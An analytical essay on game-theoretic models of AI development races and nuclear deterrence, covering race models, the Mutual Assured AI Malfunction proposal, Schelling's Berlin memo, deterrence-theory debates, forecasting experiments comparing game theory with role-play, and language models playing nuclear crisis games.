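Suppose countries A and B are each deciding whether to race towards a powerful AI system or show restraint by testing each model thoroughly before training the next. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The table lists A's payoff first.

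| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists say it *dominates* restraint, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium of this game, called the *prisoner's dilemma*, is for both to race, which gives each of them 2 when mutual restraint would have given each 3. Promises don't help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise whether or not it expected the other to keep its own. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make restraint better in both cases, but if inspectors catch only half the cheating, the penalty has to be more than 2.

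Now suppose that a race between two hurried developers would probably end in disaster, so the payoff when both race is 0 instead of 2. A country still does better to race if its rival restrains, but it now does better to restrain if its rival races, because it gets 1 instead of 0. This game is called *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It has two equilibria in which one country races and the other restrains. It also has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each country chooses at random, with odds that make the other's two options equally good. If B restrains with probability q, A can expect 3q + (1 − q) from restraint and 4q from racing. These are equal when q is one half, so each country races half the time, and both race a quarter of the time.

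A player in chicken gains by convincing the other that it can't swerve, as a driver might by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The tactic fails if both drivers use it, because neither can then avoid a collision.

The third game keeps the original payoffs but cuts the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because other countries would punish a lone racer. Each country now prefers to do what the other does. This is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. If B restrains with probability q, restraint gives A an expected payoff of 1 + 2q and racing gives it 2 + 0.5q, so A does better by restraining if q is above two thirds. Reassurance is very valuable here, because a country that lets in inspectors makes its rival think it more likely to restrain, and that alone may persuade the rival to restrain too.

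In each case, changing one number changed the advice. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These are sensible first guesses, but the modeler still has to justify the payoffs. Someone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is claiming, among other things, that being left behind is worse than a race in which both sides cut corners.

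The result also depends on whether the players will meet again. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and if one country cheats, its rival races in every later round. Cheating then gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so restraint can last if each country values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But if the race ends for good when somebody wins, there may be no later round in which the cheater loses anything.

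### Who bears the disaster

In chicken, countries race less often when the disaster is worse. If racing together gave each country a payoff of −8 instead of 0, each would race only one time in ten in the mixed equilibrium.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out a similar effect for the probability of disaster. In a simplified version of its game, two developers are each either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers can expect 59 each. If there is no disaster, an unsafe developer can expect 121.6 against a safe one, which gets 5.4, or 68 against another unsafe one. A disaster would wipe out an unsafe developer's gains. The only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe if the chance of disaster is below about 51.5 per cent, and for both to be safe if it is above about 92.1 per cent. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria,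 as in the stag hunt.

In that game the disaster falls on the developer that took the risk, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a race to artificial general intelligence in which it falls on everyone. In a simple version of the argument, whoever finishes first gets a prize V and has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses D. Finishing first is worth V − pD, and letting the rival finish first is worth −pD. The difference is V, however large D is. The paper derives this "cancellation effect" in a more elaborate model and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does nothing to deter racing.

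D cancels only if one side's restraint leaves the total risk unchanged. If a more careful country would be less likely to cause the catastrophe, or if waiting gave researchers time to make the technology safer, D would matter again. In the model, whether a government would risk everyone's survival for a lead over its rivals can therefore depend on whether it thinks holding back would prevent the risk or only let somebody else take it.

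### *Racing to the Precipice*

Real developers can choose how careful to be, rather than simply whether to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of this choice with the following parts:

- There are n teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
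- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. The number e is *enmity*. At 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

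Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise as the teams learn more about capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is one third if each team knows only its own capability, and five twelfths, or about 42 per cent, if each knows both.

A team that knows nothing about either team's capability thinks it has an even chance of winning, and with these numbers it gains nothing by reducing safety. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, and its best level of safety is half its capability. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead, because with any more safety the second team could overtake it by taking even greater risks. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance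 of disaster.

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Secrecy, where each team knows only its own capability, isn't always safer than openness. With two teams, if e and µ are both 0.5, the risk is about 78 per cent under secrecy and 67 per cent when all capabilities are public. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is under secrecy when µ is high, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is unlikely to come first in a large field.

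Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a lead only improves the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how *decisive* the race is. In the model, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. States sometimes learn that they are nearly level and drop their precautions, but more often they learn that they are far apart and compete less.

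The advice to a government deciding whether to publish what its AI systems can do therefore depends on how much a small lead is worth, which analysts have to estimate from knowledge of the technology. Openness looks dangerous if self-improving AI systems could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, because the race is then decisive. It looks better if competitors can copy each breakthrough within the year.

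### When safety work raises risk

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He and his colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but they were still uneasy when the United States tested the first bomb in 1945. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) start from this episode and ask when a state will use a technology before it knows how to do so safely.

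In the model, two states move by chance through three levels of knowledge about a technology. At any point, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the third level can use the technology safely.

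In one of their numerical examples, enmity is low and one state is in the lead. If the most powerful version of the technology carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent per use, both states can settle on waiting, and if they draw level they use a weaker version with a 5 per cent risk. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both states to use their most powerful version immediately. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous, even though each use would be safer.

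*Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this *risk compensation*. It is a reason to be careful about safety research that makes a dangerous system just safe enough to use, but a poor argument against safety research in general. In the same example, once the risk is below 17 per cent, further cuts reduce the total danger. Bitter rivals may already be using their most powerful versions, in which case any improvement helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to share their results once they have reduced the risk substantially, rather than a little at a time. The figures of 17 and 20 per cent come from invented inputs, so they don't predict thresholds for real AI systems.

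Stafford and colleagues' other main result is that a close race can be safer than an unequal one if enmity is high and the laggard still has a fair chance of winning by cutting corners. This seems to conflict with *Racing to the Precipice*, where a narrow lead is dangerous. The results differ because in the Stafford model a state that catches up has also learned how to get the same performance more safely, whereas in the older model capability and safety are separate. Which model suits frontier AI depends on whether the research that makes AI systems more capable also makes them easier to control. In both models, more enmity never makes the race safer, and this is a better basis for policy than a result that appears in only one of them.

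### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence* is AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build it alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not attempt the project. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

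The means of sabotage range from spying and secret tampering with a model's training, through open cyberattacks on data centres, to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself, partly because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

The standoff holds only if rivals can notice a dangerous project in time, damage it, and distinguish it from data centres that run everyday services. Each side must know roughly how the other would respond at each stage, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree to leave their data centres unfortified, build them far from cities, and keep large stocks of chips away from reckless governments and groups.

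The payoffs from the first race game show that deterring A depends on both how likely sabotage is and how much it would hurt A. Suppose A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing alone, and B sabotages a racing A with probability r. If sabotage leaves A with 1, the expected payoff from racing is 4 − 3r, so A should choose restraint when r is above one third. But if sabotage only destroys the project and leaves A with 3, the same as restraint, the expected payoff from racing is 4 − r, which is more than 3 unless sabotage is certain.

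Iskander Rehman and colleagues, and David Abecassis, have raised essentially this objection. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is still useful against a determined racer, because the racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its rivals could respond more severely if it carried on. This reply works if the later responses would leave the racer clearly worse off than restraint would have. To achieve that, rivals would have to threaten more than the AI project, which increases the danger of war.

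Another objection, from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress reliably than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their framework. They are right, but this doesn't show that the standoff would be stable. A government that can't see its rival's work may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

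Later work makes the problem look harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, because AI companies' private systems are often ahead of their public ones. Inspections might shorten the delay, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development and adds instability near the end, when a final burst of speed could win it.

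A related difficulty is speed. Abecassis argues that once AI systems conduct AI research without human help, they could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years, and that states could set an earlier limit if that time proved too short. They also defend leaving the limit somewhat vague. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

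In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford questions the parallel with nuclear deterrence. He and Oscar Delaney argue that retaliation would be less reliable and that a state might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their framework, MAIM, depends on prevention, so it needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker. This answers the objection as stated but exposes another weakness. A nuclear power carries out its threat only after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM would act against a company's buildings in peacetime because of what it believed the company was about to do.

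Governments could also use the threat of sabotage to enforce an agreement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the AI Futures Project's 2026 outline of how the threat of sabotage might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. With an agreement, each side would at least know in advance what it must not do. Without one, MAIM is more convincing as a warning that governments will consider sabotage than as a description of a stable balance.

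### Schelling's memo on Berlin

The record of game theorists' advice on nuclear weapons can help in judging their advice on AI. During the Cold War, John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought the United States should attack the Soviet Union immediately. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, reconstructs the argument as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side had some chance of destroying the other's weapons or its will to fight, so striking first looked better whatever the other side intended. Both superpowers nevertheless held back for four decades.

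Field concludes that deterrence works only because people are not the purely self-interested calculators the theory assumes, since a country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by retaliating. Von Neumann may instead have had the wrong payoffs, since striking first is suicidal if enough of the enemy's weapons survive.

Thomas Schelling developed this second line of thought, which became the doctrine of *strategic stability*. The doctrine aims to ensure that neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. But Schelling also wrote about using the danger of nuclear war to make an opponent give way, and in July 1961 he applied this idea to Berlin.

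West Berlin lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany, and Khrushchev had been threatening its status since 1958. NATO could not defend the city with conventional forces. American planners had to consider what the president would do if Soviet troops and their allies destroyed an American division on its way there. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) examines Schelling's answer, which he gave in a memo to President Kennedy. Schelling thought that a threat of all-out nuclear war was too extreme for Moscow to believe. He also thought that using nuclear weapons to win the local battle would either lead to a pause or escalate to general war. If the United States used them at all, he argued, the purpose should be to show Soviet leaders that the risk of general war was rising. He called this "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". Kennedy's national security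 adviser noted that the memo had made a "deep impression" on the president.

The memo describes a game of chicken in which each side chooses how much risk to create. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Moscow would lose 1 point by giving up its aims in Berlin and 100 points in a general war. Soviet leaders should then back down once they think that continuing carries more than a 1 per cent chance of war. A few nuclear explosions could easily push the risk above that. But the American president would make a similar calculation, and the plan works only if Soviet leaders reach their limit first.

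Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw that the plan left out the next moves. If the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve. Sooner or later somebody would decide to stop sending messages and strike first to gain the advantage. Nitze called it "a mug's game". His words come from a 1983 interview, so hindsight may have sharpened them, but the objection is sound. Schelling had foreseen that the Soviets might answer with limited strikes of their own, but according to Gavin this leaves open how the exchange would end.

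Schelling's plan also required the Soviets to understand the message. Gavin thinks they might have mistaken a demonstration for the start of a full attack. In Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, he gives a later example of a failed signal. During the 1973 Middle East war, the Nixon administration put American nuclear forces on alert to show resolve, but Soviet records suggest that Moscow didn't understand it.

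In Schelling's defence, he was probably writing about what to do after a conventional battle had started to go badly, when every option would have been terrible. Kennedy never tried the plan, so we can't say that it failed. The United States tried a milder version in Vietnam, where John McNaughton, a Pentagon official and friend of Schelling's, helped plan gradually increasing air raids. The raids were meant to persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South, but they failed.

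Gavin's larger criticism is that a contest of nerve between two superpowers was the wrong game. Moscow had arguably started the crisis because West Germany wanted nuclear weapons of its own. In 1963 the superpowers reached an unwritten bargain in which the United States would keep West Germany from getting the bomb and the Soviet Union would stop pressing its demands on West Berlin. Nobody could find this bargain in a two-player game about the city, because the game doesn't include West Germany as a player or a German bomb as an option.

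These are mistakes in the first two steps of building a model, and a specialist in German politics could have corrected them. A modeller could then have asked whether each side would keep the bargain. Gavin is right that a political settlement resolved the crisis, but nuclear danger may partly explain why both governments wanted one. They reached the bargain after coming close to war over Berlin and then Cuba, and Gavin says that fear of nuclear catastrophe gave them a common interest.

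### The lessons of 1914 and Pearl Harbor

Gavin also accuses Schelling and his colleagues of basing the idea of strategic stability on bad history. They worried about accidental war and surprise attack, and their main examples were the outbreak of the First World War and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

In the account of 1914 that they relied on, military timetables dragged Europe into a war that nobody wanted. Each army had to mobilise quickly for fear that another would do so first, and the politicians lost control. Most historians now think that governments made deliberate choices at each stage and knew that these might lead to war. Before Pearl Harbor, the American and Japanese governments also knew that war was likely, because for months the United States had been using economic pressure and demanding that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and give up its conquests in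 China and Southeast Asia. The attack was a surprise only in that the Americans had thought Japan would probably attack the Philippines rather than Hawaii.

If past wars came from political disputes, limiting weapons that seem to reward a first strike may do little to prevent the next war. The Cold War gives Gavin's argument some support. The bargain of 1963 came when the United States had a large nuclear advantage, which would be unstable according to the theory. Relations deteriorated in the 1970s, after the superpowers had signed treaties meant to secure stability, though Gavin doesn't claim that the treaties caused this.

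A defender of Schelling can answer that the theory does not depend on the history, because exposed missiles give both sides a reason to fire first whatever happened in 1914. The corrected account of Pearl Harbor even fits the theory fairly well. A political dispute made war likely, and an exposed fleet made a first strike attractive. Protecting the fleet would not have settled the dispute, but it would have reduced what Japan could gain by attacking.

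The defender can add that accidental war may have been rare before 1945 because armies moved slowly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to judge whether the computer was right, a decision no general faced in 1914. He concluded that the system was faulty and reported a malfunction. The same essay argues that countries confident they could retaliate after an attack have less reason to let fast AI systems into their nuclear forces. This applies Schelling's idea to a technology he was not writing about.

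The bad history therefore undermines the belief that wars often start because vulnerable weapons tempt a government to strike, and so weakens the case for the priority that strategists gave to weapons over the disputes behind them. But it gives no reason to doubt that vulnerable weapons can create this temptation. Gavin also accepts that Schelling's ideas helped the superpowers negotiate limits on their arsenals.

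### Can case studies refute deterrence theory?

In 1989 the journal *World Politics* published a dispute over whether historical cases can count against deterrence theory. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended the theory in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*. Historians of deterrence mostly study crises, and a crisis usually begins after a threat has failed to discourage a challenge. When a threat works well enough, no crisis occurs and there is little to study.

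A hypothetical example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose governments consider 100 challenges and threats deter them from 80. The other 20 become crises, and 12 of these end in an attack. A historian who studies only the crises will find that deterrence failed 60 per cent of the time, although it failed to prevent an attack in 12 per cent of all cases.

Achen and Snidal also argued that the theory concerns what leaders do rather than how they think. Archival records of confused reasoning don't refute it if the leaders acted as though they had weighed the consequences. Achen and Snidal still valued case studies as a source of ideas and of patterns for theorists to explain.

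Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein replied in *Rational Deterrence Theory: I Think, Therefore I Deter*. In their own case studies, leaders had challenged stronger opponents because they felt desperate or had misread the other side. Stein had studied Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel, which Egyptian leaders chose to launch even though they knew Israel was militarily stronger. Lebow and Stein thought the theory assumed leaders who were free of pressure at home and could tell challenger from defender, and they found few leaders like that. They also complained that the theory didn't specify enough about what leaders want and how they see their situation, so a supporter could fill in the gaps after the event to fit almost any outcome.

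Achen and Snidal have the better argument about how often deterrence works, because a collection of crises can't establish that rate. Lebow and Stein are more convincing about advice, because someone choosing a threat needs to know whether the opponent will notice it, believe it and be free to give way, and case studies are good evidence on all three. Their complaint about filling in the gaps afterwards also suggests that anyone who builds a model should write down the payoffs beforehand, along with the behaviour that would count against them. For MAIM, it would count against the payoffs if a government knew a rival was about to automate AI research completely, had the means to disrupt the project, and left it alone.

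## Comparing analogy, game theory and role-play on the same conflicts

Disputes like the one in *World Politics* are hard to settle because each side picks its own cases. A fairer test applies several methods to the same cases and counts how often each predicts the outcome. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green ran such a test in the early 2000s, partly with J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School.

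### The conflicts and the forecasters

Green's main results cover eight real conflicts. In one, from 1975, Iraq massed troops on the Syrian border and threatened to bomb a new dam on the Euphrates while Syria was filling the reservoir behind it. The others included a threatened strike by American football players, a hostile bid for a telephone company and a sit-in by Dutch artists. Participants read a description of no more than two pages, usually with the names changed, and Green discarded forecasts from people who identified the case.

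For each conflict, everyone chose from the same list of three to six possible decisions. A forecast counted as correct if it picked the option closest to what happened. In the dam dispute, Syria could release more water, or Iraq could bomb the dam or declare war, and the correct choice was that Syria released water. Someone choosing at random would have been right 28 per cent of the time on average.

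For the first experiment, reported in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 sent forecasts. They had a median of about six years' experience and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. Green and Armstrong later recruited specialists in conflict and forecasting through professional mailing lists. Some simply made a prediction, while others used structured analogies, in which the forecast came from the past case the expert rated most similar.

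The last method was *simulated interaction*, which forecasts a decision by having people play the parties and recording what they decide. Most of the players were university students. For a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, it worked like this:

1. Each player read one role and adopted it before reading about the dispute. A group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator.
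2. The two sides met in character and could also talk privately. The mediator waited elsewhere until they asked for help or half an hour had passed.
3. After about an hour, each player marked the option that matched the group's decision. If time had run out, they marked what they thought the group would have decided.
4. Green repeated this with new groups. Of 22 groups, 18 arrived at the real outcome.

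### Results

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Game theorists | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artists' sit-in | 17 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 29 | 18 | 57 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 23 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
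| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 22 | 36 | 38 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 43 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
| Euphrates dam | 33 | 75 | 50 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 50 | 73 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 46 | 62 |

These results surprised people. For *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what results they expected. Their median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play.

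Unaided experts did only slightly better than students who also forecast unaided and were right 29 per cent of the time, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007). Experts who thought more time was unlikely to change their answer were right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the less confident experts.

Structured analogies worked best for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Their forecasts were right 60 per cent of the time, but there were only 23 of them, or about three per conflict. The procedure's fixed rule also seems to have helped. In 22 instances, an expert's own prediction contradicted the analogies that expert had listed. Those predictions were right 25 per cent of the time, while applying the rule to the same analogies was right 45 per cent of the time. Green and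 Armstrong also tried four rules that pooled all the analogies, some of which weighted them by similarity, but these were right only 39 or 40 per cent of the time.

Someone using role-play in practice would run several groups and take the most common decision. On that basis, the role-players were right about seven of the eight conflicts, and the game theorists about three. The role-players were wrong only about the artists' sit-in, where the government gave in to the artists' demands.

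### Why the published figures differ

Green's papers give slightly different numbers for mostly the same data. The 2002 paper reports that game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, because it includes a conflict between a drug company's board and the consumers of one of its drugs. Game theorists were right 84 per cent of the time on that conflict, against 76 per cent for role-play. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued for leaving it out because nobody played the consumers, so there was no interaction to simulate, and Green agreed.

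Green also began to count one ambiguous option in the supermarket case as half right, which lowered the game theorists' score there from 31 to 23 per cent. The first paper had 99 forecasts by game theorists. Subtracting the 19 about the drug company and one unclear answer, then adding 22 for three new conflicts, gives the 101 in the 2005 paper. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) has 102, the expected total if the unclear answer was still included.

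Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), counts 98 forecasts by 21 game theorists, while the 2005 paper has 23 game theorists. The thesis reports 45 per cent for structured analogies instead of 46. It counts 60 forecasts by experts who worked alone, whereas Green and Armstrong count 97, including some by experts who consulted colleagues.

Most of these changes hardly matter, but dropping the drug company does. With it included, the averages over nine conflicts would be about 37 per cent for game theorists, 31 per cent for students using unaided judgement and 63 per cent for role-play. Role-play would still be far ahead, but game theorists would have done better than students. The drug company's board had nobody to bargain with, which may be the situation where a model of self-interested choice works best.

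### Objections

Eight conflicts is a small sample, even with hundreds of forecasts. Most game theorists forecast several conflicts, and everyone who forecast a given conflict read the same description, so one misleading paragraph could affect dozens of answers. The 2002 paper's statistical tests treated these forecasts as independent. The 2005 paper uses a better test, which compares the methods' scores conflict by conflict. If role-players and game theorists were equally accurate, the probability of role-players leading in all eight would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4 per cent. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but Green didn't choose the conflicts at random, so the lead might be smaller in others.

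A more damaging objection is that the game theorists don't seem to have built any models. Five economics students gave the explanations accompanying the first experiment's forecasts an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying game theory. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of it were right more often, 48 per cent against 33, though the difference could be chance. Green answers that he was testing what game theorists do when someone brings them a practical problem, and that they would presumably have built models if they had expected this to help. That is a fair defence of his test, but a modeller who spent a week interviewing the parties and checking the payoffs would be using a different method, which Green didn't test.

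The experimenters also had a stake in the outcome. Armstrong had been recommending role-play for years, and the role-play results for four of the first six conflicts came from his earlier work. With the permission of the journal's editor, he told Green that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to reviewers. He then published a favourable commentary on it. There he argues that the design favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and knew their names would appear, and he asks for someone who believes in game theory to repeat the study.

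In the published figures for the five conflicts that Green added himself, role-players averaged 66 per cent and game theorists 38, so the result doesn't depend on Armstrong's cases. Green knew how most of the conflicts had ended when he drew up the lists of options, and hints may have slipped into the material. But the game theorists read the same material and should have benefited from any hints too.

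Two other commentaries, by Ido Erev and colleagues and by Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theory may suit some conflicts better than others. Green responded by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists' accuracy on these was 39 per cent, up from 26 per cent on the earlier five, but the role-players' was 63 per cent.

No independent team appears to have repeated the full comparison. Other researchers have tested structured analogies on different problems, such as forecasting how large projects will turn out, but without game theorists or role-players working on the same cases. Role-play's advantage is large and consistent enough to justify trying it when a decision matters, though an analyst shouldn't rely on the 62 per cent figure.

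### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, reports much better results from a formal model. Specialists on the country or organisation in question first list everyone who will try to influence a decision, and estimate what outcome each party wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares. The model then calculates which parties could gain by pressuring which others, adjusts their positions, and repeats this until further rounds would change little. It is an *expected-utility* model, meaning that each party weighs what it could win or lose from a challenge by how likely each result is.

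A much simpler calculation shows how much depends on the specialists. Suppose three parts of a government are deciding how strict to make an export control, on a scale from 0 to 100. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Party | Preferred strictness | Influence | How much it cares | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade ministry | 20 | 60 | 0.8 | 48 |
| President's office | 50 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
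| Defence ministry | 90 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |

Each party's weight is its influence multiplied by how much it cares. One simple forecast is the weighted median of the parties' positions, which here is the president's 50. But if the specialist rates how much the president's office cares at 0.1 instead of 0.4, the office's weight falls to 10. The trade ministry then has more than half the total weight, so the forecast drops to 20.

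The Long Now Foundation's *Predictions & Prescriptions* describes Bueno de Mesquita as ignoring the parties' culture and history. Culture and history still affect the forecast indirectly, because someone has to know the president well enough to choose between 0.4 and 0.1 as an input. Olaf Helmer wanted political experts to contribute to RAND's mathematical game in much the same way.

The usual evidence for the model is a CIA evaluation that found it 90 per cent accurate. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, said in a profile published by the Hoover Institution that the agency had tested it on scores of issues before the events happened. In Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, he said he had used the model well over a thousand times and that it was always right when it disagreed with the experts.

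The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Feder had used the model for years, so he wasn't a neutral judge, and the CIA hasn't released the dates of the forecasts. The figure also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. If 85 out of 100 proposed policies fail, someone who predicts failure every time will be right 85 per cent of the time. By one common account, the agency's ordinary analysts were also right about 90 per cent of the time and the model's advantage was that its forecasts were more precise, which would still be useful but much less impressive.

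A critic quoted in *experts who predict the future* (2009) complained that outsiders couldn't check the computer model because it was proprietary. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita answered similar doubts from Philip Tetlock by pointing to hundreds of real-time forecasts in peer-reviewed publications, some of them in direct competition with other models. He then tested a newer version on European Union decisions, and *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) reports that it beat its rivals in most tests. This is better evidence than the CIA figure because other researchers can examine it, although he was testing his own model.

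The 90 per cent can't be compared with the game theorists' 31 per cent, because the questions and the scoring were different. If Feder is right, the model predicted better than specialists while using information that specialists had supplied. Green and Armstrong's rule similarly predicted better than experts by using the experts' own analogies. Experts may therefore fail to use some of what they know about a conflict when they make a forecast.

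### Language models as role-players

Role-play is slow and needs a lot of people. Green used 492 participants to produce 105 forecasts. AI language models could play thousands of games with little time and labor, if they behaved enough like the people they were representing.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from a list of actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.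 Occasionally a simulated accident made an action more extreme than the model had intended.

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme but an accident escalated it to all-out war. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever picked any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 was restrained in its four open-ended games against the other models and lost them all, but when games had a time limit, it escalated sharply and won six of eight.

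The rules probably explain some of this. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions therefore lost territory, while nuclear war had no consequences for it outside the game. Likewise, of RAND's two Cold War games, only the one with fixed rules led to nuclear war. In Payne's study, the deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the story.

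Payne thinks such games could become a powerful tool, but only after researchers have compared the models' play with human behaviour. The early comparisons are discouraging. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models and national security experts played the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded, and they couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. This last problem matters most for forecasting, because role-play is supposed to show how the particular parties to a conflict will behave. Newer models may do better, but researchers would need to test them.

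Payne's games had no real outcome to compare with the models' choices. A direct test would have language models play disguised real conflicts, as Green's students did, and count how often they reached the actual decision. Green's eight conflicts are unsuitable because their descriptions have been online for years and the models may have learned the answers in training. Using unresolved conflicts would avoid this problem. Until someone runs such a test, an analyst can use the models' games to look for moves nobody had thought of, but shouldn't treat the share of games that end in war as a probability.

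### Applying the results to a new technology

None of Green's conflicts concerned an unprecedented technology. The closest was at the steel company, where managers had to decide whether to buy expensive new equipment, and even there the difficulty was predicting how they would settle their differences. The results are therefore evidence about how firms and governments will act, not about how capable a technology will become or how much harm it could do.

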